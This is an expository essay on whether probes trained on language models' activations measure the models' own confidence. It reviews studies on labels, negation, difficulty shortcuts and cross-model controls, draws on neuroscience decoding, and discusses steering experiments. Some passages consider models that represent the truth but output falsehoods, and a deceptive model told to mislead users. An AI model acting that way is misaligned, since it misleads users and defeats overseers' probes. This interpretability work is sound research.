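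If the labels are the model's own answers, the training penalty is still lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels, which is now the probability that the model will answer "true". Suppose the model always gives the answer it considers more probable. It then answers "true" every time whether its credence that Agadir is in Morocco is 0.55 or 0.99, so the ideal score is 1 in both cases. If the model is nearly certain but a prompt tells it to play a character who is bad at geography, it might answer "true" only 30% of the time, and the ideal score would be 0.3. The ideal score equals the credence only if the model answers "true" with a probability equal to its credence, which is an assumption about how it turns confidence into words.

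Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on a label of this kind. The small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions. The probe used the model's activations just before the first word of each answer to separate 147 upcoming refusals from 402 upcoming wrong answers. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. Kazei then converted the probe's direction into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The probe had found the first word of the refusal, since the ten highest-scoring items were all versions of "as" and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

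This probe would be a poor guide to how unsure the model is. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also explains why we should expect a refusal probe to work better than a correctness probe. The model produces the refusal, so its activations must encode it somewhere, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

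Probes trained on different labels can give completely different results. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one set of probes on whether a model's answers were correct and another on the confidence the model stated. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The study infers that the model probably represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it states. That may be right, but the correctness labels came from an answer key, not from the model.

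In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) obtained opposite rankings from the same activations. They studied failed attempts at hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models. In some attempts, a single step made a correct answer practically unreachable. In others, the model could still have succeeded if restarted from any point the researchers checked. They trained a calibrated "confidence probe" on whether final answers were correct, and another probe partly on how often the model succeeded when restarted from different points.

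For the 8-billion-parameter model, the confidence probe scored the attempt with a fatal step above the recoverable attempt in 76% of comparisons, and the other probe did so in 40%. If the model has a single degree of confidence in its answers, at least one of the probes isn't ranking attempts by it. Subhnil and colleagues point out that the probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

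### Negated statements

The label only determines what a probe is trained to predict, so researchers need experiments to find out which features of the activations it uses. In an early experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They then tested the probes on scientific facts left out of the training, and on negated versions of such statements, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

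| Layer | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on negated facts | Accuracy on negated facts after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

An accuracy of 0.373 is well below chance, but higher than the just under 0.2 that a probe would get if it ignored the word "not" altogether. Such a probe would misclassify the negations of nearly all the statements it had classified correctly. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added all the original scientific facts in affirmative form and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but the probes still did only slightly better than chance.

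Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that had learned any of these would have done well on the original test. Researchers can exclude some of them with better data, but not all, because they can only label statements on which there is a settled view. This makes it hard to separate what is true from what informed people accept.

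The negation result may not carry over to other probes and models. Bao and colleagues question it and suspect that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The failure can also be avoided by adding negated statements to the training data. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers showed in 2024 that this separates truth from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), which a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes together. The failure still shows how a probe can be accurate on its test data, and even calibrated there, while tracking something other than truth.

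### When the probe and the output disagree

In another early study, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J factual questions and compared the probabilities they gave to possible answers with the outputs of probes. The probes were logistic regressions trained on the final layer to predict whether an answer was correct. In one example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that "yes" is wrong.

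The probes were more accurate than the outputs on all three datasets, but the margins varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5% and the outputs' was 61.8% on yes–no questions from web searches, compared with 88.6% and 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on a collection of true and false claims. The probes were also much better calibrated. Some researchers had taken such results to mean that models "know" the truth but output something else.

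Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and output by how confident each was. If a model knew the truth and output a falsehood, we would expect the probe to be confidently right where the output was confidently wrong. This was common only on the collection of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. Elsewhere, either the probe or the output was usually unsure. Often the output was confidently wrong and the probe gave a probability near one half, which improves calibration but doesn't show that the model knew the answer. On other questions, the output was confidently right and the probe was unsure.

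The probe and the model's outputs made different errors, so a weighted average of their probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on science questions, averaging raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. The probe therefore missed some information about truth that was available to the model and present in its outputs.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the probes' advantage came from training on labelled examples. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs became more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the true and false claims, but the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on the yes–no questions. Some of the probes' better calibration is therefore to be expected, since they were trained on thousands of labelled answers and the original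 model was not.

### Question difficulty, length and answer format

Many recent studies train probes to estimate whether a model's own answer will be correct, often before the model has written it. Such a probe can do well by recognizing hard questions, without any information about how sure the model is. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, found that probes on a forecasting model already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They take this as a sign that much of the forecast is fixed early, but a probe that only recognized which news questions are hard to forecast could produce the same result.

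Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Some subjects were much easier for Llama than others, and a question with two possible answers is easier to guess correctly than an open one.

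Seo and colleagues then made these shortcuts less useful. On the ParaRel dataset, they trained and tested on different subjects. The text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, they removed the two-option questions, which left the classifier at 0.55 and the probe at 0.73. So subject and answer format explain a large part of the usual results, but not all of them. The remaining gap between the probe and the classifier probably overstates what is specific to Llama, because the classifier's small encoder may not capture facts about the question, such as how obscure a person is, that a larger one would.

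Prompt length is easier to control for. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of 444 programming tasks to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco subtracted the part of each activation that length could predict linearly, the probe still reached 0.842, so it was measuring more than length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and without a control for difficulty, the 0.842 could almost entirely reflect how hard each task was.

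For long pieces of reasoning, the text can be a strong predictor. Subhnil and colleagues' confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or retracted a step, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information in the activations.

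The probe's remaining advantage after such controls varies from model to model. Kazei compared correctness probes with the best of four classifiers based on the question's wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate on the 784 factual questions and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure older facts. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe's lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

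Kazei suggests that training explains this. Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention nothing similar. Such training would make an estimate of the model's own reliability useful, and a probe might find that estimate. Size can't explain the result, since the Llama model is smaller than Qwen3-4B. But with so few models to compare, the training explanation is only a reasonable guess.

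### Another model's activations

A stricter control replaces the features of the question with the activations of a different language model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, from either the target's activations or those of another model that had processed the same question. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. If a probe reads the target's private confidence, the target's activations should predict its correctness clearly better than the other model's do.

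On the full test sets, another model's activations predicted the target model's success in mathematics as well as the target model's own did. For factual questions, only Gemma's own activations gave an advantage. But pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama's activations could predict Qwen's success by estimating Llama's.

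To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations then had an advantage over the other model's for all three models. When they repeated the analysis with the larger Qwen3 32B added, the average advantage on two datasets was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. The target's activations still had no advantage on mathematics, and on one mathematical dataset the other model's activations were usually better.

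This control rules out difficulty that all models share, and it leaves a small signal specific to each model on factual questions. The signal was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, a pattern Ashuach and colleagues connect with the retrieval of facts from memory. A model's confidence ought to depend on whether it has retrieved the relevant fact, but it may depend on this much more or much less than the probe's score does.

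### Comparisons within a single question

The most direct way to hold difficulty constant is to use the same question twice. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared activations for a problem with those for a copy that contained an error, so the probe can't succeed by detecting which problems are hard. It could still react to surface features of the changed value, such as its digits, units or size. To check for this, the study also tested probes on types of error absent from their training data.

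Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared different answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on every token. Kirin sampled four answers to each logic puzzle and applied a probe to the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any conclusion. In a first experiment, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's probabilities for its own tokens.

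Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles with a stronger baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, including its length, the number of proof steps and which option was correct. The right-hand column of the table comes from 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle.

| Information used | AUROC across puzzles | Correct answer scored higher, same puzzle |
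|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across puzzles, the activations were no better than the baseline, and adding them to the baseline improved it by 0.053, which could be due to chance. Without the second experiment, the probe's lead in the first would have looked like strong evidence that the activations reveal how well the model is doing. Within a puzzle, however, the probe did clearly better than chance. Difficulty, prompt length and answer format are the same for both answers, so they can't explain the 74%.

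The remaining signal seems to come mostly from timing. Across all 237 such pairs, Kirin found that the probe picked the correct answer 76% of the time when the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe apparently detected that the model was about to settle on an answer too quickly. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, scoring 75% on the 73 pairs, so an observer could have made these predictions from the visible text without access to the activations.

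The result has not yet appeared elsewhere. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related version of the model. Neither figure is clearly different from chance.

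## How did neuroscience separate the decoder's uncertainty from the brain's?

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began training classifiers, which they call decoders, on recordings of brain activity. A decoder works much like a truth probe. Researchers show someone two kinds of picture, record the brain's response to each, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two sets of recordings. Many of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A successful decoder shows that the recordings differ between the two kinds of picture, but the rest of the brain may not use that difference, and the decoder's uncertainty about a picture may not match the viewer's.

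### Who receives the information?

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal to a receiver. They argue that a physical signal is information only if it makes a difference to some receiver. In most brain imaging, the experimenter is the receiver and studies what she can work out from the recordings. To learn what the brain represents, we have to study what the rest of the cortex can extract from the same activity.

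Their main example is a thermostat, in which a temperature gauge sends current through a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs whenever current flows. In another, each burst of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. An engineer who measured only the current couldn't tell which design she had. Encryption is a more extreme case, because a well-encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key. A decoder is like a key that the experimenter made using labelled trials, and the brain may not have the same one.

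The same goes for single neurons. A neuron might fire strongly whenever an animal sees an object, but if its firing rate never affects anything else in the brain, the rate isn't part of the brain's code for that object. The rate could be a by-product, and the brain could be using the timing of the firing instead.

Researchers often reply that the activity they recorded predicts the animal's choices. De-Wit and colleagues accept this as some evidence, but not as proof. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most visual input, sends its output mainly to other visual areas. The motor cortex, which produces the button press, probably doesn't receive V1's signals directly. De-Wit and colleagues therefore want researchers to trace cause and effect from one area to the next.

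### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examine the step from decoding to representation. They call it the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the case for it from four premises:

- If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
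- If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it from that pattern.
- A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
- A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.

Ritchie and colleagues are willing to work with an informational view of representation, and they object mainly to the premise about linear classifiers. Neuroscientists already refuse to draw the inference from more powerful classifiers, which can extract information that the brain couldn't use. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that a powerful enough decoder might classify images accurately from retinal recordings, but that wouldn't make image classification the retina's main purpose. The truth probe that looks up sentences in an encyclopedia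 has the same fault.

Linear classifiers seemed safer because a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a biologically plausible method can still be "informationally greedy", meaning that it uses any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

Their best evidence comes from V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about the neural code. V1 represents the orientation of lines and edges, and decoders can recover orientation from fMRI recordings of it. But a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that respond to each orientation. The decoder might be using slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, irregularities in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the outer edges of the picture. So even when a region represents what a decoder recovers, the decoder may be relying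 on something else.

More accurate decoding doesn't solve the problem. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region specialized for motion. Poor decoding can also mislead. In macaques, fMRI decoders failed to recover a face's identity from regions where recordings of individual neurons show that it is strongly represented.

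Confidence can be decoded from a surprising amount of the brain. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* reports decoding confidence in at least one participant from 99.5% of cortical regions. That figure is not corrected for the number of tests. If 50 people took part, chance alone would produce at least one success at the usual 5% threshold in about 92% of regions. Under the strictest correction the figure was still 26.5%, but decoding confidence from these regions does not show that all of them help to compute it.

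Ritchie and colleagues also consider whether the dictum would hold if the decoded information were linked to behaviour. In one experiment they discuss, people had to tell shapes apart. Decoders could recover the shape's category from both the early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on trials that the person got right, while decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the answer was right. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers.

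Even so, Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting behaviour is not enough. A region can carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't take its information from that region. The information may also be in a format that needs further processing before the brain can use it.

Ritchie and colleagues propose that researchers combine the structure of the activity with a psychological model to predict behaviour in more detail. For example, people usually take longer to classify things close to the boundary between two categories. If a decoder's boundary matches the one people use, activity close to it should go with slow responses, and two studies found this pattern. This is better evidence than the decoder's accuracy, but it is still correlational, since a second region with a similar structure would predict the same response times. Ritchie and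 colleagues acknowledge that these results don't settle what the brain represents.

### Two posteriors from the same activity

Uncertainty is harder to study than orientation or motion. An experimenter can check a decoded orientation against the picture on the screen, but can't check a viewer's uncertainty this way. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) explain that uncertainty is a property of an observer's representation of the world, but it is easy to forget which observer is meant.

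A posterior is a probability for each possible state of the world given some evidence. Lange and colleagues distinguished two ways to connect a posterior with neural activity in a 2023 paper cited in *How to test Bayesian models using neural data* (Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner, 2025). In Bayesian decoding, a researcher uses the activity as evidence and computes how probable each state of the world is. In Bayesian encoding, the brain has its own internal model of how the world produces its sensory input, and the activity represents the posterior under that model.

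Suppose an owl has to tell whether a sound came from the left or the right. It grew up in a place where three quarters of sounds came from the right, and its brain still assumes this. In the laboratory, half the sounds come from each side. One pattern of activity in its auditory system is three times as likely after a sound from the left as after one from the right.

| | Odds of left before the sound | Strength of the evidence | Odds afterwards | Probability of left |
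|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's decoder | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Owl's internal model | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

The decoder's 0.75 is perfectly calibrated in the laboratory, and it is the right number for guessing which loudspeaker was on. The owl's posterior is 0.50, so it has no more reason to turn left than right. The activity could still represent the owl's 0.50 if the brain areas that control its head treat left and right as equally likely when that activity occurs.

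Glaser and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the decoder's side. Some decoders include prior information about what they are decoding, such as how often a rat visits each part of a maze. Their output combines that prior with the information in the neurons, much as a truth probe's score depends on the base rate.

The two posteriors can also differ because the experimenter has information that the animal lacks. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021), in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, built a mathematical model of how barn owls locate sounds from the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. In the experiments they model, the experimenter varies the amount of noise in the sound from trial to trial, and the owl isn't told the level. An ideal observer who doesn't know the level must average over all the possible levels, so its posterior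 will generally differ from that of an ideal observer who does, even though both make the best possible use of their evidence.

When the noise level was unknown, the model reproduced the main features of the owls' head turns, which became more variable and drifted towards the front as the noise increased. Dehaene and colleagues then studied the owl's uncertainty by assuming it equals the ideal observer's. They say that the two might differ and that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly measured an animal's moment-to-moment uncertainty in this task. The fit to the head turns makes the assumption more plausible, but an owl could turn its head like an ideal observer without representing the ideal observer's uncertainty.

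Their simulations also exposed a weakness in the common method of varying how informative a stimulus is and looking for a feature of neural activity that varies with it. Several features correlated with average uncertainty, including how broadly each neuron responded to different delays. But none gave an accurate estimate of uncertainty on a single trial, which required the activity of the whole population. Truth probes have a similar problem when they separate hard questions from easy ones but provide little information about individual answers.

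Lengyel and colleagues think researchers should test assumptions about the brain's internal model before asking how neurons encode a posterior. Most studies instead start by assuming what variable the posterior is over, such as the direction of motion. But the same neural responses can imply different codes under different assumptions about the internal model.

Their test uses pairs of stimuli that look different but should lead to the same posterior. Suppose some neurons estimate how fast an object moves relative to its background. An object moving at 5 degrees per second against a background moving at 2 should then produce the same posterior as one moving at 8 against a background moving at 5. If the proposed model is right, the neurons should respond identically to both, however they encode probabilities, so different responses would show that the model is wrong for that area. So far Lengyel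 and colleagues have illustrated the method on simulations with known answers, not on brain recordings. The method is attractive because it looks for the brain's own posterior without first choosing a decoder.

### Does decoded uncertainty predict what people do?

Another approach is to decode uncertainty from a person's brain activity and test whether it predicts their behavior. In one fMRI experiment, 32 people saw a striped pattern for 1.5 seconds. After a 6-second wait, they reported its tilt and then rated their confidence on a continuous scale. The researchers used activity in the early visual areas to decode a probability distribution over possible tilts on each trial, and took a wider distribution to mean more uncertainty.

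The decoded tilts correlated with the real ones at 0.60. People reported more confidence when the decoded distribution was narrower. Eye movements, blinks and the overall strength of the visual response showed no significant relation to confidence, so they didn't explain the result.

In the experiment, people's reports of the tilt also varied slightly more when the decoded uncertainty was high. The correlation was 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. Part of this could reflect the picture and not the state of the viewer's brain, because diagonal stripes are harder to judge than horizontal or vertical ones. With tilt held constant, the correlation was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.21), which is weak evidence for an effect on behaviour beyond the difficulty of the picture.

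*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution in the human visual cortex* (2023) provides stronger evidence for such an effect. In this fMRI study, decoded uncertainty about the direction of motion predicted how variable people's responses were, even in a statistical model that allowed for differences between directions and between people. The Bayes factor was 157, so the data were 157 times as probable if the relation exists as if it doesn't. Head movements, gaze and the average strength of the brain's response didn't explain the result.

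Decoded uncertainty predicted how people responded in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be only an artefact of the decoder. But variable responses don't show that the brain represents its uncertainty, because noise in the visual cortex could make a person's answers vary without the person having any idea how noisy the signal was. Someone who measures a table with a loose tape measure will likewise get scattered results even if she is certain that each one is exact. Consistent with this, the motion study concludes that its decoder captures fluctuations in the quality of the cortical representation.

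Stated confidence is a better test because it depends on how sure the person is, not only on how well she does. But it leaves other explanations open. A lapse of attention might blur the visual response and also make the person less confident because she noticed the lapse. The experiment with striped patterns partly addresses this, since attention usually strengthens the overall visual response and that strength was unrelated to confidence. The brain might also compute confidence from a different signal that is correlated with the one the researchers decoded.

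A correlation between decoded uncertainty and a person's confidence also doesn't show that the two are equal. The person's confidence could vary with the decoded uncertainty and still be far too high throughout. Xue (2024) tested the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, that confidence reflects the probability of being correct, in three perceptual tasks. Under this hypothesis, people who learn how difficult a task is should change how much evidence they require before reporting high confidence, but participants hardly changed it. A decoder calibrated separately for easy and hard tasks would adjust for difficulty, so its scores would differ from people's confidence.

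### What is different about language models

Researchers can observe a language model much more directly than a brain. A typical fMRI voxel in V1 contains around 40,000 neurons, according to de-Wit and colleagues, and yields a single signal for all of them. In a language model, researchers can record every activation exactly. They can also read the weights that later layers apply to those activations, so they know which parts of the model could be the receiver. Much of this is still uncertain in the brain.

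Even with complete recordings, a linear probe still uses whatever information in the activations helps predict the labels, whether or not the language model uses it. The model's later layers also compute weighted sums of activations, so they could plausibly use the quantity the probe reads, but the sum that best fits the labels need not resemble any that they compute.

Language models also lack the natural variation that the brain experiments depend on. A person's visual cortex responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, so researchers can hold the picture constant and compare uncertain moments with confident ones. A language model that processes the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding errors, so researchers have to change the activations themselves to vary its state while keeping the text fixed.

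Researchers can test directly whether a language model's later layers respond to what a truth probe reads, because they can change the model's activations with great precision. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations at one layer, let the model continue, and compare its behaviour with an unmodified run on the same text. For example, they could raise the sum that the probe computes for "Agadir is in Morocco" and see whether the model hedges less about Agadir. They can also change the activations by the same amount in a random direction, to check whether any change that large would have the same effect. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to shift one chosen pattern of activity in a person's brain without changing anything else.

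## Is it enough that the model uses the quantity the probe reads?

A probe can be calibrated even if only the researcher uses its scores. The leading candidate for what more is needed to show that a probe reports the model's confidence is the use condition, which requires the model itself to use the quantity the probe reads to guide its behaviour, as confidence does. A model can respond to activation steering without using the probe's number, so whether steering shows that the model meets the condition depends on how strictly we interpret it.

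### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model into two parts at one layer. The upstream part turns a sentence into an activation vector h, and the downstream part turns h into an output. Harding proposes three criteria for when activations represent a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural:

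- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents a word's part of speech and can misrepresent it. In a revised version, Harding calls a representation incorrect if it leads the downstream part of the model to process a sentence as though it had a property it lacks.

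A truth probe's accuracy on new statements is evidence only that the vector h contains information about whether they are true. To test whether the model uses that information, Harding proposes an intervention that removes it from h and leaves the vector otherwise unchanged. The intervention has to target the information as the downstream part of the model decodes it, which may not be how a probe decodes it.

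The misrepresentation criterion helps with the earlier example, in which a model repeats the goldfish myth while a calibrated probe gives the myth a score of 0.10. Whatever leads the model's later layers to treat the myth as true misrepresents the myth. The probe's score is about right, so it can't be the quantity causing the mistake.

Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information criterion nearly identical to Harding's but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects that Harding's use criterion is relative to a task, which it argues a general account of representation should not be.

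The range of tasks in which a model uses the quantity matters, because confidence normally affects many kinds of behaviour. A traveller's credence that Agadir is in Morocco affects which flights she looks at, how she answers a quiz and whether she checks a map. If a model uses the quantity only when it has to label statements "true" or "false", the quantity may do no more than prepare the model to produce one of those two words.

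Herrmann and Levinstein have a use criterion specific to belief, which requires that the model tend to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. In their imagined experiment, a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, its advice is worse but still sensible for someone who doubts that umbrellas work. That is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

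They also explain why it is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of belief than one of grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both perform better with true beliefs, but they give opposite answers. Nobody understands the overall algorithm of a language model well enough to predict in general what it will do with a belief.

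### From an effect on behaviour to a number

The claim that a model uses what a probe reads can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- Changing the quantity changes the model's behaviour.
- Changing the quantity has the effects that a change in confidence would have, across different tasks.
- The size of the number fits the model's choices.

An effect on behaviour is easy to produce and is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true or false, and alter its activations along a candidate truth direction. If the model then makes more mistakes, this suggests that it was using the direction. But a vector that only made the word "false" more likely would have the same effect.

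Effects across several tasks are better evidence. Raising the model's confidence that Agadir is in Morocco should make it hedge less, abstain less and hold its position when a user objects. If the prompt tells it to mislead the user, the same change should make it more likely to name some other country. Simply making the model more likely to output "Morocco" would not do this. The effect should also be specific to Agadir. A vector that makes the model hedge less on every question may have reduced its caution rather than raised its confidence. Similarly, people leave more questions blank when an exam penalizes wrong answers, although they are no less sure of what they know.

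Even if a probe passed every such test, we would learn at most which claims the model is more confident in, not how confident it is. For example, a model might answer whenever the probe score is above 0.6, and steering the score upwards might make it bolder in every task. If we square every score, 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. The model still answers in the same cases, whenever the squared score is above 0.36, and raising the squared score still makes it bolder in every task. The same is true of any other conversion that keeps the scores in the same order, so we can't use these tests to determine whether the model is 80% or 64% sure about Agadir. Calibration may favour 0.8 over 0.64, but only because 0.8 fits the labels better.

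The tests might not even determine the order, because the model's later layers may compute one function of the activations, g(h), while the probe computes another, s(h). Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, x and y. The probe computes the log-odds of truth as s(h) = x + y, while the later layers use g(h) = 2x.

| | x | y | Probe's log-odds, x + y | Probe score | Model's log-odds, 2x | Model's confidence |
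|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical statement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Same statement, steered | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Unusual statement | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The two readouts agree as long as x and y are equal. Steering along the probe's direction adds the same amount to x and y, so the readouts still agree and the experiment looks like a complete success. The readouts differ only for the unusual statement, but researchers could also find the difference by changing y alone, which would move the probe score without affecting the model's behaviour.

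### Common sources and actual use

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated which parts of a model a probe's score comes from. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the share of correct answers. They then used causal tracing, which damages a model's input and checks which activations repair the output when restored. For questions about simple facts, such as who owns Google Street View, they replaced the input for the subject with zeros and restored the original activations one place at a time.

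If a restored place brought back, say, half of the lost probability of the correct answer, it tended to bring back about half of the lost probe score. This held reasonably well in most cases across eight Llama and Gemma models. In a second experiment, Teplica and colleagues switched off single components. The effects on accuracy and on the probe matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though less closely than in the first experiment. They conclude that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the same parts of the network as its answers.

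The experiments show that the answer and the probe score depend on the same earlier activations, but not that the model uses the score or anything equivalent to it. The model doesn't receive the probe's output. Teplica and colleagues treat the probe as a proxy for the model's own estimate, but this assumes the link that the use condition is supposed to establish. We would also expect a probe trained to predict accuracy to give lower scores when damage to the model lowers its accuracy.

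In some cases, the probe score and the probability of the correct answer did not move together. Restoring the word "Google" in the question about Street View raised the probe score but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google", below its level in the damaged run.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that the model uses the quantity the probe reads. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then received each question again with its own answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its incorrect ones. It changed 97% of the incorrect answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted.

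The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the answer, which the model processes before the request to check it. A probe trained on the model's verdicts predicted them with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the answer's actual correctness. Another probe predicted whether a changed answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.614, but the model's stated confidence and token probabilities were close to chance.

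To test causation, the researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at two later positions had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict there too. A probe can therefore accurately read a quantity at a position where that quantity doesn't affect the behaviour being tested.

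An experiment can also make it look as if a model doesn't use a quantity when it does. If the model stores the quantity in two places, removing one copy may have no visible effect. When the researchers replaced only the activations at the line break, nothing changed, but the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, the usual measure of discrimination, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.82 after they replaced the last token's activations and 0.31 after they replaced those at both positions.

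These results link activity at the line break to both checking and revising, so they are evidence of more than an effect on a single output. But they don't show that the model uses the probe's score. The researchers restored a whole vector of 5,376 numbers, whereas a probe reads one weighted sum of them. The model needs something in that vector, but it could be something other than the sum the probe reads.

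### Testing the scale with payoffs

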